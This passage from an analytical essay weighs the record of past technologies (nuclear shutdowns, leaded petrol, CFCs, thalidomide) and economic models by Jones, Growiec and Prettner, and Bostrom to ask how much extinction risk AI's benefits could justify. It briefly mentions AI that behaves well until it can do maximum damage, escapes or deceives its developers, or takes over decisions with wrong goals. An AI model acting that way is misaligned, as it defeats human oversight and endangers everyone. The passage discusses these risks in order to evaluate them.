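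In Japan the deaths had a different cause, higher electricity prices. Every reactor had stopped by May 2012, and utilities replaced them with imported fossil fuels, which raised household prices by different amounts and at different times across regions. The largest increase was 38 percent, in Tokyo, which had relied on reactors for 28 percent of its power. Prices in Okinawa, which had no reactors, rose 14 percent. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) used these regional differences to compare monthly deaths in 21 cities from 2007 to 2014. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity, especially for heating in winter, and more of them died in very cold weather. The paper estimates at least 1,280 extra deaths in those cities between 2011 and 2014. Since the cities hold 28 percent of the population, that suggests more than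 4,500 nationwide, if people elsewhere responded in the same way.

For comparison, one projection puts the eventual deaths from Fukushima's radiation at 130. A brief on the same research, the Cato Institute's *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, adds an estimated 1,232 deaths from the evacuation. The evacuation was a precaution, so it isn't obvious whether to attribute those deaths to the accident or to precaution. Either way, closing the reactors probably killed more people than the accident did.

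This supports More's complaint that regulators overlook the victims of delay. But Kharecha and Hansen's calculation leaves out the risk that matters most to the critics, deaths from the spread of weapons-grade material, because nobody can estimate them. If civilian reactors had raised by 2 percentage points the chance of a nuclear war that kills 100 million people, the expected loss would be 2 million lives, slightly more than the reactors saved. Reactors may not have raised the chance at all, but four decades of pollution data cannot show whether they did.

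### Warnings that people ignored

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collects the opposite kind of case. It examines whether people could have acted sooner on credible warnings about fourteen hazards. The first clear warning about asbestos came in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last forms of it until 1999.

Leaded petrol took less time, but it exposed far more people. Doctors had known for centuries that lead is poisonous, and several workers died while making the additive in 1924. Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that many experts warned of the health danger at a one-day hearing in the United States in 1925. Companies sold it anyway. The Nation (2000) estimates that about 68 million young children had toxic exposures to lead from petrol between 1927 and 1987. According to *Ethyl lead gas history*, leaded petrol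 had left the American market by 1986 and Europe had banned it by 2000. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

Governments moved faster on CFCs, the refrigerants that destroy ozone. Two chemists raised the alarm in 1974, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed on limits two years later. Avoiding worse damage was partly luck. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on ozone, pointed out that industry could have based the same products on bromine instead of chlorine. Bromine destroys ozone almost a hundred times as effectively, so the hole might have covered the whole world in the 1970s, before anyone understood the cause.

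A slow regulator did the most good in the case of thalidomide. A West German company began to sell the drug in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It caused malformed limbs or other defects in about 10,000 children, and the company withdrew it in 1961. Frances Kelsey, an official at the American drug regulator, refused to approve it without better evidence of safety, and so probably spared thousands of American children. But the drug now helps people with leprosy and a bone marrow cancer, so a permanent ban would also have harmed patients.

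The European Environment Agency thinks society neglects such warnings because prevention has clear, immediate costs, while the harm from inaction is vague, spread over many people and years away. More's complaint is nearly the reverse, and both descriptions fit some cases. Anyone could see the harm when a drug caused a child to be born with missing limbs, but no parent could tell that lead had taken a few points off a child's IQ. Officials avoid whichever harm they expect people to blame them for, which depends on the technology.

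PreventionWeb, summarising the agency's second volume, adds that some companies hid evidence of risk and that some scientists played it down, at times under pressure from vested interests. It also notes that people now adopt new technologies faster than before, so a mistake can affect more people before anyone understands it.

### How often the alarm was false

Neither the Pessimists Archive, which Andreessen cites, nor the agency's first volume can show how often warnings are right. The archive leaves out the alarms that proved justified, and the volume leaves out the false alarms.

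Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tried to fill that gap in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. The editors of the first volume had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received no suitable ones. So Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on it and scientists later had at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the suspected risk did not exist.

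Only four of the 88 passed: saccharin, food irradiation, a maize disease called Southern leaf corn blight, and the American swine flu scare of 1976, when the government vaccinated tens of millions of people against an epidemic that never came. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks. Sceptics had listed acid rain as a myth, for example, but it did damage sensitive mountain forests. In another third, including mobile phones and brain cancer, the evidence was still too uncertain. In most of the rest, regulators had never acted or had traded one risk for another, or critics had defined the risk too narrowly.

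Hansen and Tickner go too far in concluding that false alarms are rare and that nobody should avoid precaution for fear of them. Their figure of four in 88 is the share of alleged false alarms that a strict test confirmed, not the share of all warnings that were false. The test does not count undecided cases as false alarms. If all of those cases proved harmless, there would be about 33 false alarms, or nearly two in five of the 88.

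The test also excludes some of the worst mistakes. The claim that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine causes autism does not count because no regulator acted on it, although frightened parents kept their children unvaccinated. Nuclear power could not count either, because reactors do pose a real risk, which Germany mistakenly replaced with a larger one. A review limited to false alarms will miss overreactions to real risks, which are what Aaronson and Alexander complain about. Still, the review is useful because it shows that many of the stories advocates tell about needless panic are wrong, since the danger was real in about a third of the 88 cases.

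### Why people object

Calestous Juma, who taught technology policy at Harvard, examined nearly six centuries of resistance to new technologies in *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016). His main conclusion is that people mostly resist because they fear loss, not because a technology is new. They may fear losing their income, standing or way of life, and they resist hardest when they expect a few people to get the benefits while everyone bears the risks.

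Rulers in the Middle East and Europe tried to close coffee houses, where people met and talked politics. American dairy producers persuaded Congress to tax margarine in 1886, and several states later required shops to sell it dyed pink. In 1942 the American musicians' union stopped its members from making records because recorded music was replacing live players.

These histories weaken the claim that past opponents were bad at predicting. The dairy producers talked about public health, but they were protecting their market, and margarine did take customers from them. The musicians were right that recordings would reduce their work. Neither group's opposition is much evidence of how well a disinterested expert can foresee danger. The critics of leaded petrol had no rival fuel to sell, and they were right about the danger. A count of failed warnings should therefore give less weight to warnings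 from people who stood to lose money.

This test is hard to apply to AI because the companies building it can have financial motives both to warn of its dangers and to play them down. Some of the loudest warnings come from the people who build the systems, who would apparently lose revenue if everyone slowed down. But large companies can also gain from rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) predicts that big technology firms will shape whatever rules governments write for them.

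### What a clean record rules out

Humanity survived the harms in all the cases so far. Advocates can reasonably say of these cases that society makes errors in both directions and has still come out far ahead. Step 6 also requires evidence that the next technologies won't cause a harm that humanity doesn't survive.

Suppose that people have adopted 100 technologies, that each had the same probability p of ending everything, independently of the others, and that none did. The chance of such a clean record is

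(1 − p)^100.

If p were 10 percent, the chance would be less than 1 in 37,000, so the record practically rules out a risk that high. By the usual convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would have produced so clean a record less than 5 percent of the time. The highest value that survives is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295,

or about 3 percent. At that risk, the chance of surviving 50 more technologies is 0.9705^50, which is 22 percent. So a perfect record over 100 cases is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a future that most worlds would not survive.

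The 3 percent figure is only an upper bound, and the same record also fits a risk of zero. Laplace's rule of succession gives a figure in between. It starts by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After 100 successes, it gives the next technology a 1 in 102 chance of being fatal and the world a 67 percent chance of surviving 50 more. That starting assumption is very pessimistic, since it treats a 90 percent risk as no less likely than a 1 percent risk. A more optimistic assumption would produce a lower estimate of the risk.

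The ceiling falls as the number of cases rises:

| Past cases without ruin | Highest risk per case at 95 percent confidence | Chance of surviving 50 more at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 percent | about 1 in 3 million |
| 100 | 3 percent | 22 percent |
| 1,000 | 0.3 percent | 86 percent |
| 10,000 | 0.03 percent | 98.5 percent |

The record should include only technologies that might have caused ruin. An advocate might claim the bottom row or better because people have invented far more than 10,000 things, but that total includes inventions like margarine, which could not have ended civilisation however badly they turned out. Nuclear weapons belong in the record, and perhaps engineered viruses and a handful of others, which puts it nearer to the top row. Even that record is incomplete, because nuclear weapons still exist and could yet cause ruin.

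The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same. If inventions grow more powerful over time, the early ones are little guide to the later ones. For example, ten thousand years of experience with ploughs, looms and clocks is almost no help in judging the danger of altering a virus in a laboratory.

Bostrom's urn gives similar numbers. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the urn contains black balls, and that if it does, one ball in a hundred is black. After 100 safe draws, they should lower the 50 percent to 27 percent. If only one ball in a thousand would be black, the same draws should lower it only to 47.5 percent. So a clean record is good evidence against a common danger, but it does little to rule out a rare one.

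### What survivors can observe

Some critics think the record deserves even less trust than this. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that people can never find their own extinction in their past, so their history makes such disasters look rarer than they are. The paper is about natural catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes.

Here is a simple version of their model. In some period of the past a catastrophe had a probability P of occurring, and if it occurred, humanity's ancestors had a probability Q of surviving it. Among the worlds that still have people in them, the share that had a catastrophe is

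PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

With P at 50 percent and Q at 10 percent, the share is 0.05/0.55, or 9 percent. Survivors who estimate the danger from the frequency in their own records will therefore put it at less than a fifth of its real size. As Q approaches zero, catastrophes disappear from survivors' records, however likely they were. The same seems to apply to inventions. In series B from the first section, every surviving civilisation has an unbroken history of success.

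The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He accepts that people could not have discovered a catastrophe that wiped out life on Earth, but denies that this biases estimates of risk based on the past. An older example from the philosopher John Leslie helps explain why. A prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, who all fire, and he survives. Although he could not have observed his own death, he should conclude that they probably meant to miss, because his survival was much more likely if they did. Similarly, the fact that people are here to read the record is evidence that the risk was low.

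Whether survival counts as evidence makes a large practical difference. Suppose someone initially thinks it equally likely that every technology carries a 3 percent risk of ruin and that every technology carries a 0.01 percent risk. The chance of a clean record over 100 technologies is 4.8 percent at the higher risk and 99 percent at the lower. If survival counts as evidence, the probability of the higher risk falls from 50 percent to 4.6 percent, and the world has about a 96 percent chance of surviving 50 more technologies. If survival does not count as evidence, because survivors were bound to see a clean record, the probability stays at 50 percent and the chance of surviving 50 more is only about 61 percent.

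If there is only one civilisation, Thomas seems to have the better argument. The formula correctly gives what survivors will find in their records, but people who want to know P must also ask how likely they were to survive, and worlds with a low P have more survivors. Philosophers still disagree about the case where the universe contains many civilisations. Some of them would then survive even at a high risk, so the answer depends on whether "we survived" is more informative than "somebody survived".

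Even if Thomas is right, step 6 is still not safe, because ten or so relevant cases are a small sample. His argument lets the advocates give the record its ordinary weight as evidence, which is the weight it already has in the table.

### Which past cases resemble AI

We cannot use statistics to decide which cases to count. Alexander says people may use the "inside view", judging a project by its own details rather than by the average of its class. His bin Laden example makes this hard to deny in principle. He anticipates the usual reply, that opponents of nearly every technology could also point to details. Andreessen makes that reply about jobs, and Dickinson extends it to the law. Dickinson argues that since the printing press, people have marvelled at new technologies, then feared them, then passed laws against them that protected established firms and discouraged experiment. He thinks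 courts can deal with AI by applying old rules about fraud, contracts and injury, as they have with earlier inventions.

Dickinson's pattern is real, but it comes largely from media such as novels, comic books, film, radio, cable television and video games. All of these frightened people who worried about morals or children's minds, but none could have caused human extinction. His remedy also works only if a harm leaves someone to sue, someone to pay and a court to hear the case. That holds for most harms AI might cause, including defamation, fraud and faulty products, but not for ruin.

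Everyone in this dispute relies at some point on the details of particular technologies. People are confident that margarine could not have ended the world because they know roughly what fat can do, not because most technologies have been safe. Without such knowledge, the only assurance would come from counting past cases, and there are few of them.

People say "this one is different" about every invention, so the claim cannot help identify the dangerous ones, but a trait that only some inventions have might. Asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs spread widely before the damage became obvious, the damage took years to appear, and the material stayed in people's bodies or surroundings after they stopped using it. Coffee and recorded music have none of these traits. However, such traits are easy to find in hindsight, so a fair test would check for them in all inventions, including the harmless ones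 that also spread fast.

Critics give several reasons to treat AI differently from past technologies. Alexander's main one is that other technologies "fail in predictable and limited ways", whereas a faulty AI might behave well until it could do the most damage. Another is that AI models can be copied. A bad batch of a drug harms the people who take it, but millions of copies of one model share the same fault, so their failures would not be independent.

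In the most ambitious argument, AI belongs to a different class, encounters between a more capable party and a less capable one. Peoples with better weapons have often conquered and enslaved those without them, and human beings have taken most of the habitat of other large animals. The weaker side has fared terribly in such encounters. But in those cases the stronger party had its own purposes before the two met, and the weaker party had no part in designing it. People train AI systems and can test them before release. The analogy cannot settle whether training gives the systems the aims that people intend, which is the point in dispute.

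An invented example shows how far a trait should move someone away from the class. Suppose that one technology in a thousand could end the series. Nine in ten of those would show some warning sign, and so would one in a hundred of the harmless ones. A technology that shows the sign then has a probability of being dangerous of

(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.083.

That is about 8 percent, or 83 times the average for its class. If half of all harmless technologies showed the same sign, the probability would be only about 0.18 percent. "Opponents always say that" is therefore a strong objection to a vague warning, but it is weak when the warning is specific and people could not have made it about most earlier inventions. For AI, critics would need to show that few technologies that turned out well had concealed faults or faults shared by millions of copies, and advocates would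 need to find harmless technologies that had such faults.

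## How much risk of catastrophe the gains would justify

The record of past technologies rules out only high risks of ruin, so nobody can use it to determine how dangerous AI is. People can still ask how much risk AI's benefits would justify. A risk of 2 percent or 10 percent would be acceptable if the limit were one in three, but far too high if it were one in three hundred.

Several writers have weighed growth and longer lives against extinction to find the highest risk of catastrophe worth accepting. Their answers range from under 1 percent to 97 percent. Most of that range comes from different assumptions about what money and extra years of life are worth and whose lives count, and very little comes from disagreement about AI.

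### Growth against survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year, five times the American average of the past 150 years. Each year of using it carries about a 1 percent chance of human extinction, a figure he says he made up. Society decides how many years to use the AI. If people survive, they then stop using it and keep their higher income permanently.

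To find the stopping point, Jones needs to know what people would pay to stay alive. American estimates put a year of life at about 250,000 dollars, and the average American consumes about 40,000 dollars' worth of goods and services a year. A year of life is therefore worth about six years' consumption. Call this ratio v. Another year of AI adds 10 percent to consumption and brings a 1 percent chance of losing everything, so it is worth having as long as

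0.01 × v < 0.10, or v < 10.

The AI is worth using at v = 6, but v rises as people get richer, because they value life more and an extra dollar less. They should stop using the AI when v reaches 10, and how soon that happens depends on their risk aversion.

Economists express risk aversion as a number. If it is 1, doubling someone's income halves the worth of an extra dollar, which is the logarithmic utility that Daniel Bernoulli proposed. If it is 2, doubling the income cuts the worth of an extra dollar to a quarter. Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's. With logarithmic utility,

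v = 6 + log c,

which reaches 10 only when log c = 4, and consumption is then about 55 times today's. At 10 percent a year that takes 40 years. The cumulative risk is 40 × 0.01 = 0.4, so the probability of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent. A society with this utility function should accept a one in three chance of extinction in order to become 55 times richer.

With risk aversion of 2, the formula is v = 7c − 1, and v reaches 10 when people are only 57 percent richer. That takes four and a half years, with a 4 percent risk of catastrophe over that time. With risk aversion of 3, they stop after 2.4 years and the risk is 2 percent.

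The logarithmic answer is also sensitive to the hazard rate, which nobody knows to within a factor of two. If the rate is 2 percent a year instead of 1, the AI is worth using only while v is below 5. Since v is already 6, even the society that would have run the AI for 40 years should not start.

The choice should also depend on income. At risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of 2.5 and should want the AI even at the 2 percent hazard rate, while someone who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and should refuse it even at 1 percent. Jones points out that poor countries, and poor people in rich ones, have more reason to accept the risk. By the same reasoning, the people who run AI companies should be among the most cautious, because they are very rich.

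Unlimited wealth hardly changes the result for a risk-averse society. With risk aversion of 2, the utility of a year is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and cannot exceed 7. If the economy would not otherwise grow, infinite wealth would justify an extinction risk of at most one in seven. Jones assumes that it would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year, which would bring people closer to the utility ceiling and halves the acceptable risk to 7.1 percent. With risk aversion of 3, the limit is 2.6 percent. With logarithmic utility, which corresponds to risk aversion of 1, utility has no ceiling, so any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable in return for infinite wealth. Jones finds this implication unappealing and says that it fits with economists' usual preference for risk aversion above 1.

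### Why longer lives raise the limit

An AI that could make the economy grow by 10 percent a year might also cure cancer and heart disease. In a second version of the model, society runs the extinction risk once, at the moment of adoption, and successful AI may also cut the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Jones finds these limits:

| Risk aversion | 10 percent growth | 10 percent growth and half the death rate | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and half the death rate |
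|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35 percent | 57 percent | 93 percent | 95 percent |
| 2 | 4.9 percent | 29 percent | 7.1 percent | 30 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 26.5 percent | 2.6 percent | 26.9 percent |

For a cautious society, halving the death rate matters far more than infinite wealth. Extra money loses value as it accumulates, but extra years of life are the same kind of good that extinction would take away. In this model, people discount the future by 2 percent a year, half because they may die and half because they care less about later years. A steady benefit of one unit a year is then worth 1/0.02, or 50 units. Halving the death rate lowers the discount rate to 1.5 percent, which raises the value of the same benefit to about 67 units. A society that cared only about this change should accept an extinction risk of up to 1 − 50/67, or 25 percent. The gain in wealth accounts for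 the rest of the risk the society should accept.

Caring more about the future widens the gap between the limits on acceptable risk with and without medical gains. Jones lowers the discount rate until the value of the future shrinks by only about half a percent a year after accounting for deaths. With risk aversion of 2 and no medical gains, the limit for infinite wealth falls from 7.1 percent to 3.1 percent. With medical gains, it rises to 91 percent, because a society that values distant generations also values longer lives for the many people in them.

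That last result is a reason to doubt the model, because only a society that takes the gamble gets the longer lives. If later generations could get the same medicine by waiting until AI was safer, they would gain nothing from haste and could lose their long lives to extinction. Jones acknowledges that he leaves out safety research and that it may be best to wait until the risk has fallen as far as it can.

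He also mentions that his method treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people feel extinction is worse, and for them the limits should be lower.

### A cautious planner

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a more cautious conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), where "p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. They argue that very fast growth and extinction risk would both come from handing important decisions to AI. As long as people make those decisions, their pace holds economic growth to about its historical 1.75 percent a year. If AI takes over the decisions as well as other work, the economy can grow by 20 to 30 percent a year, about as fast as computing power has, but nobody could then correct an AI with the wrong goals.

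They divide p(doom) into four probabilities: that such AI arrives (p1), that it takes over (p2), that its goals are wrong from the start (p3), and that goals which began well go wrong later (p4). Then

p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4.

If all four probabilities are one half, p(doom) is 19 percent. In another illustration, AI is certain to arrive and 80 percent likely to take over, but each kind of failure has a probability of only 10 percent, and p(doom) is 15 percent. Comparing only these similar risks would miss a roughly tenfold difference in the chance of a takeover that goes well, which is 6 percent in the first case and 65 percent in the second.

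Growiec and Prettner conclude that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to avoid the risk of catastrophe, and might do without the technology if the risk can't be removed. They say this conclusion fails only if utility is unbounded, meaning that risk aversion is 1 or less.

How low the limit falls also depends on a technical choice. Their utility function measures consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to stay alive. A simplified version of their model shows how much this matters. Suppose that there is a single risk at the moment of takeover, that growth rises from 1.75 to 30 percent a year, that people discount the future at 3 percent a year, and that risk aversion is 1.5. If C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum, utility is 2 − 2/√C, and the limits are as follows:

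| Today's consumption, as a multiple of the minimum | Share of the highest possible utility already reached | Worth of a year of life, in years of consumption | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 75 percent | 6 | 16 percent |
| 100 | 90 percent | 18 | 6 percent |
| 1,000 | 97 percent | 61 | 1.9 percent |
| 47,000 | 99.5 percent | 432 | 0.28 percent |

An analyst would get the bottom row by comparing an income of 47,000 dollars a year with a minimum of one dollar. People in that row have almost nothing left to gain, so they should refuse nearly any risk. But they would also pay about 20 million dollars for an extra year of life, which would be strange. The top row matches the American estimates that Jones uses, and its limit on risk is more than fifty times higher.

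Growiec and Prettner note that when people discount the future, a boom can outweigh even certain extinction at a later date. With the assumptions of the top row, including the 3 percent discount rate, the planner should prefer 30 percent growth followed by certain extinction after 63 years to ordinary growth forever, though hardly anyone would agree. At the lowest discount rate they consider, 0.2 percent, the limit in the top row falls from 16 percent to about 4 percent.

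A society can also pay to reduce the risk before deciding whether to take it. American estimates value the life of a 40-year-old at about 10 million dollars, so removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth about 100,000 dollars to that person, or two and a half years' consumption. A safety programme that removed only a tenth of that risk would still be worth 10,000 dollars per person. These estimates are based on people's choices about small risks to themselves, so they leave out the value of future generations, and nobody could pay such amounts for many risks at once. But they are so high that a large safety programme is worth its cost even if it has only a modest effect. Growiec and Prettner call the present underinvestment in AI safety "alarming". The weak point in such arguments is the assumption that more spending would reduce the risk, which cannot be established from a utility function.

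### The patient who will die anyway

Nick Bostrom, who proposed the urn of inventions, thinks that people who compare advanced AI to Russian roulette overlook that everyone now alive is going to die. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) instead compares developing it to surgery that might kill a patient with severe heart disease. Without the surgery, his risk of dying on any one day is small, but it adds up, and the disease will eventually kill him.

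About 170,000 people die every day, so about 7 million would die during the six-week delay that Amodei announced. If an immediate launch would prevent all those deaths, the delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.09 percentage points to save as many lives as it lost. But delaying one company's model by six weeks would lead to far fewer than 7 million deaths, since no model now in training would end death on the day of its release. Even a very capable AI would need years to develop treatments, test them and get them to patients.

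For the simplest calculation, Bostrom assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence with a probability x of killing everyone at once then raises average life expectancy if

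(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97 percent. If the technology would add only 20 years, the condition is (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit is 33 percent.

Bostrom thinks the 97 percent figure may be too low, because an AI with bad goals might not kill everyone. But the calculation counts only people alive now, as he acknowledges. It also values the 1,400th year of life as much as the coming year, and compares only two options, launching now and never launching.

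Changing those assumptions lowers the limit. If people discount future years at 3 percent, as in one of Bostrom's later models, 40 years shrink to a present value of about 18 and 1,400 years to about 33. The limit falls to 44 percent, because most of the extra years are too far away to count for much. Bostrom also allows for risk aversion, since few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. His value of 0.26, taken from health economics, lowers the limit only from 97 to 93 percent on its own, but to 35 percent when combined with discounting. The 0.26 applies to years of life, while the values of 1.5 or 2 in the other models apply to money, so the lower number doesn't show that Bostrom is more reckless. His limits are high for the same reason that Jones's are when AI lowers the death rate.

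### How long to wait

Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk every year, so he asks when to launch the technology. Waiting may make sense for the same reason that a patient who expects surgeons to improve may do well to postpone an operation.

Suppose that a launch today has a probability P of killing everyone. Waiting one more year does three things for the average person:

- It reduces the launch risk by some amount, which is worth that amount times 1,400 years.
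- It adds one ordinary year of life before the launch.
- It brings a chance of dying during the year, at today's death rate. That costs the person 1,400 years times the chance that the launch would have succeeded, 1 − P.

Dividing everything by 1,400 gives a rule. People should keep waiting as long as

yearly fall in launch risk + later death rate > today's death rate × (1 − P).

The later death rate in the rule is the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch, which is 1 in 1,400, or about 0.07 percent. This is so small that the rule mostly compares the fall in launch risk with the number of people who die while waiting for the launch.

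If the launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth of its value every year, it declines at a continuous rate of 10.5 percent a year. In the model, today's death rate is 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year.

| Years waited | Launch risk | Gain from waiting another year, in percentage points | Cost of waiting another year, in percentage points | Average remaining life if launched then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
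| 0 | 50 percent | 5.3 | 1.3 | 700 years |
| 5 | 30 percent | 3.2 | 1.8 | 875 years |
| 9.4 | 19 percent | 2.0 | 2.0 | 910 years |
| 20 | 6 percent | 0.7 | 2.3 | 813 years |
| 40 | 0.7 percent | 0.1 | 2.5 | 537 years |

In the model, the best delay before launch is 9.4 years, which fits Bostrom's summary that it is usually a single-digit number of years. The launch would still have a 19 percent chance of killing everyone. Waiting 40 years would cut that risk to under 1 percent, but 63 percent of the people now alive would have died by then.

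Slower safety research can make the best wait shorter. If the risk fell by half every year, people should wait about four years. If it fell by only 1 percent of its value a year, they should launch at once, despite a 50 percent risk of catastrophe, because too many of them would die before the technology became much safer. A government that took the model literally would therefore launch sooner if safety research were nearly hopeless than if it were making rapid progress.

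Discounting the future and assuming better lives after launch change the launch date but leave the overall pattern the same. In this example, a 3 percent discount rate lengthens the wait to about 11 years, because the distant years that favor an early launch count for less. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the wait shortens to less than seven years, because impatient people want the better life soon.

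The model assumes a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year, which gives the right average lifespan but places too many deaths in the near future, when most people are still fairly young. About 200 million people would die in the first year, more than three times the real number of about 62 million (170,000 a day, or about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year). If the rule used the real rate, people should wait about 20 years and launch at a risk of 6 percent. The people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, so the best wait for them is somewhere between 9 and 20 years. This correction favours waiting longer, even for someone who accepts everything else in the model.

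Under the rule, people of different ages should also prefer different launch dates. In the same example, someone with a 10 percent chance of dying each year, as is common in extreme old age, should want a launch within about four months. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that superintelligence is supposed to bring, and should prefer to wait as long as the risk of catastrophe keeps falling and their own death rate has not yet risen with age. Bostrom adds that poor and sick people have less to lose and more to gain, so he thinks a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should favor an earlier launch.

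### Fast to the harbour, slow to the berth

Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence and before they release it widely, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it in their work. He suspects that the easiest discoveries would take weeks or months, and that progress would slow after a year or so.

Suppose the launch risk is 20 percent. Before the system exists, research lowers that risk by 5 percent a year, or about 1 percentage point at first. The deaths during a year of waiting outweigh this gain, because they are as bad as 2 points of risk, so waiting isn't worthwhile. Once the system exists, research lowers the risk by 70 percent a year, an initial rate of 24 points a year. People should then delay the release until the risk falls to about 2 percent, which would take just under two years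 if the 70 percent rate held.

Bostrom therefore advises moving quickly towards the capability and being ready to pause before release, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Many people who want a pause would instead stop before anyone builds such a system. Bostrom's advice assumes that developers can study the system without its escaping or deceiving them, and that they will then actually stop, even with competitors close behind and a finished product to sell. A pause after the system is built also comes too late if building it is itself the dangerous step.

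In a more elaborate version, developers don't know the risk and learn about it from tests. Each time research has cut the risk by another fifth, they run a test that the system fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk. They should release the system early if it keeps passing and hold it back if it keeps failing. This policy is better than any fixed release date, for the reason Sunstein gave for paying to keep an option open. But the tests in the model can only pick out a terrible system, and can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. Bostrom also warns that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision.

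He does not claim that his models justify any particular policy. He warns that governments might call a pause too early and discredit the idea, drive the work into secret military programmes, or turn a short pause into a permanent ban. These dangers are plausible, but haste could go wrong in as many ways, and he does not list those.

### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom says the paper shocked people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. Haggstrom says few people have influenced his own thinking about AI more than Bostrom. His main complaint is that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whose importance Bostrom's earlier work did much to establish. Haggstrom thinks that by calling this omission a limit on the paper's scope, Bostrom gives himself a way to disown a reckless conclusion after publishing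 it.

Bostrom has told other critics that he doesn't believe that only existing people matter. He regards that view as one part of a wider moral outlook, worth studying separately, as his earlier papers studied the opposite view. He also argues that it is closer to how governments behave, since they spend far more on present citizens than on people who might live in future millennia. That is true, but caring less about future people is different from not caring whether any exist, and even a small concern for them changes the result.

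For example, suppose that people could wait until superintelligence was perfectly safe, by which time everyone now alive would have died. A hundred later generations, each as large as the present one, would then live for 1,400 years. An immediate launch would give the present generation 1,400 years as well, but would put all hundred later ones at risk. If every generation counts equally, the launch is worth it only if

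(1 − x) × 101 × 1,400 > 40 + 100 × 1,400,

so the limit falls from 97 percent to just under 1 percent. If each future person counts for only a hundredth as much as a living one, the limit is still only 49 percent.

Haggstrom also objects that the calculation relies on an idea of what is good for people rather than on what they want. He thinks ordinary people, if asked, would not accept a 95 percent, 20 percent, or even 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in order to live to 1,000. He may be right, although people accept dangerous operations when ill that would sound mad to them when healthy. Their answers would depend on whether they believed they could live that long.

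Haggstrom's strongest objection is the lack of consent, since a heart patient risks only his own life. The same objection counted against Cowen's toss. Haggstrom doesn't require everyone to agree, but he wants the support of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom discusses how the interests of old and young differ, but not who should decide between them. If the old should want a launch within months and the young should want to wait for decades, averaging their interests gives neither group a reason to give way.

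Another critic pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says that his probability of doom could also stand for the share of humanity that dies. Read that way, the arithmetic that allows a 97 percent chance of extinction also favours killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous, yet anyone who cares at all about the future should prefer it to the gamble, because the survivors could have descendants.

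Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, and was not meant to show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. He added that killing people at random differs morally from letting technology advance, and that the lottery would leave its survivors and victims with extremely unequal lives. These are good reasons to reject the lottery, but they also suggest that average life expectancy is a poor guide to the gamble, because it does not account for any of them.

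Several readers questioned the assumption that only superintelligence can greatly extend life. Bostrom does say that if people became confident that ordinary medicine would soon cut deaths from ageing by 90 percent, they could reasonably wait 50 years for a much safer launch. But he doesn't estimate how likely that is, and his limit on acceptable risk depends on it. If ordinary medicine had a one in ten chance of giving people now alive the same 1,400 years, his simple limit would fall from 97 to 87 percent. If the chance were three in four, it would fall to 24 percent.

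Other readers pointed out that extinction may not be the worst outcome. A few people who controlled superintelligence might keep everyone else in servitude for centuries, using medicine to prolong their lives. The calculation counts death as zero and gives no outcome a negative value, so it leaves out futures worse than death. Including them would lower every limit in this section by an amount that nobody knows how to estimate.

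### Getting from 0.28 to 97 percent

A single calculation can produce both extremes. The first four rows of this table use the same utility function, with risk aversion of 1.5 and growth that rises from 1.75 to 30 percent a year. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it, and the last two count only years of life.

| Assumption | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Consumption is already 47,000 times the minimum, and people discount the future at 3 percent | 0.28 percent |
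| A year of life is worth six years' consumption, as in American estimates | 16 percent |
| The technology also raises remaining life from 40 to 1,400 years | 54 percent |
| People do not discount the future | 98 percent |
| Income no longer counts, only years of life | 97 percent |
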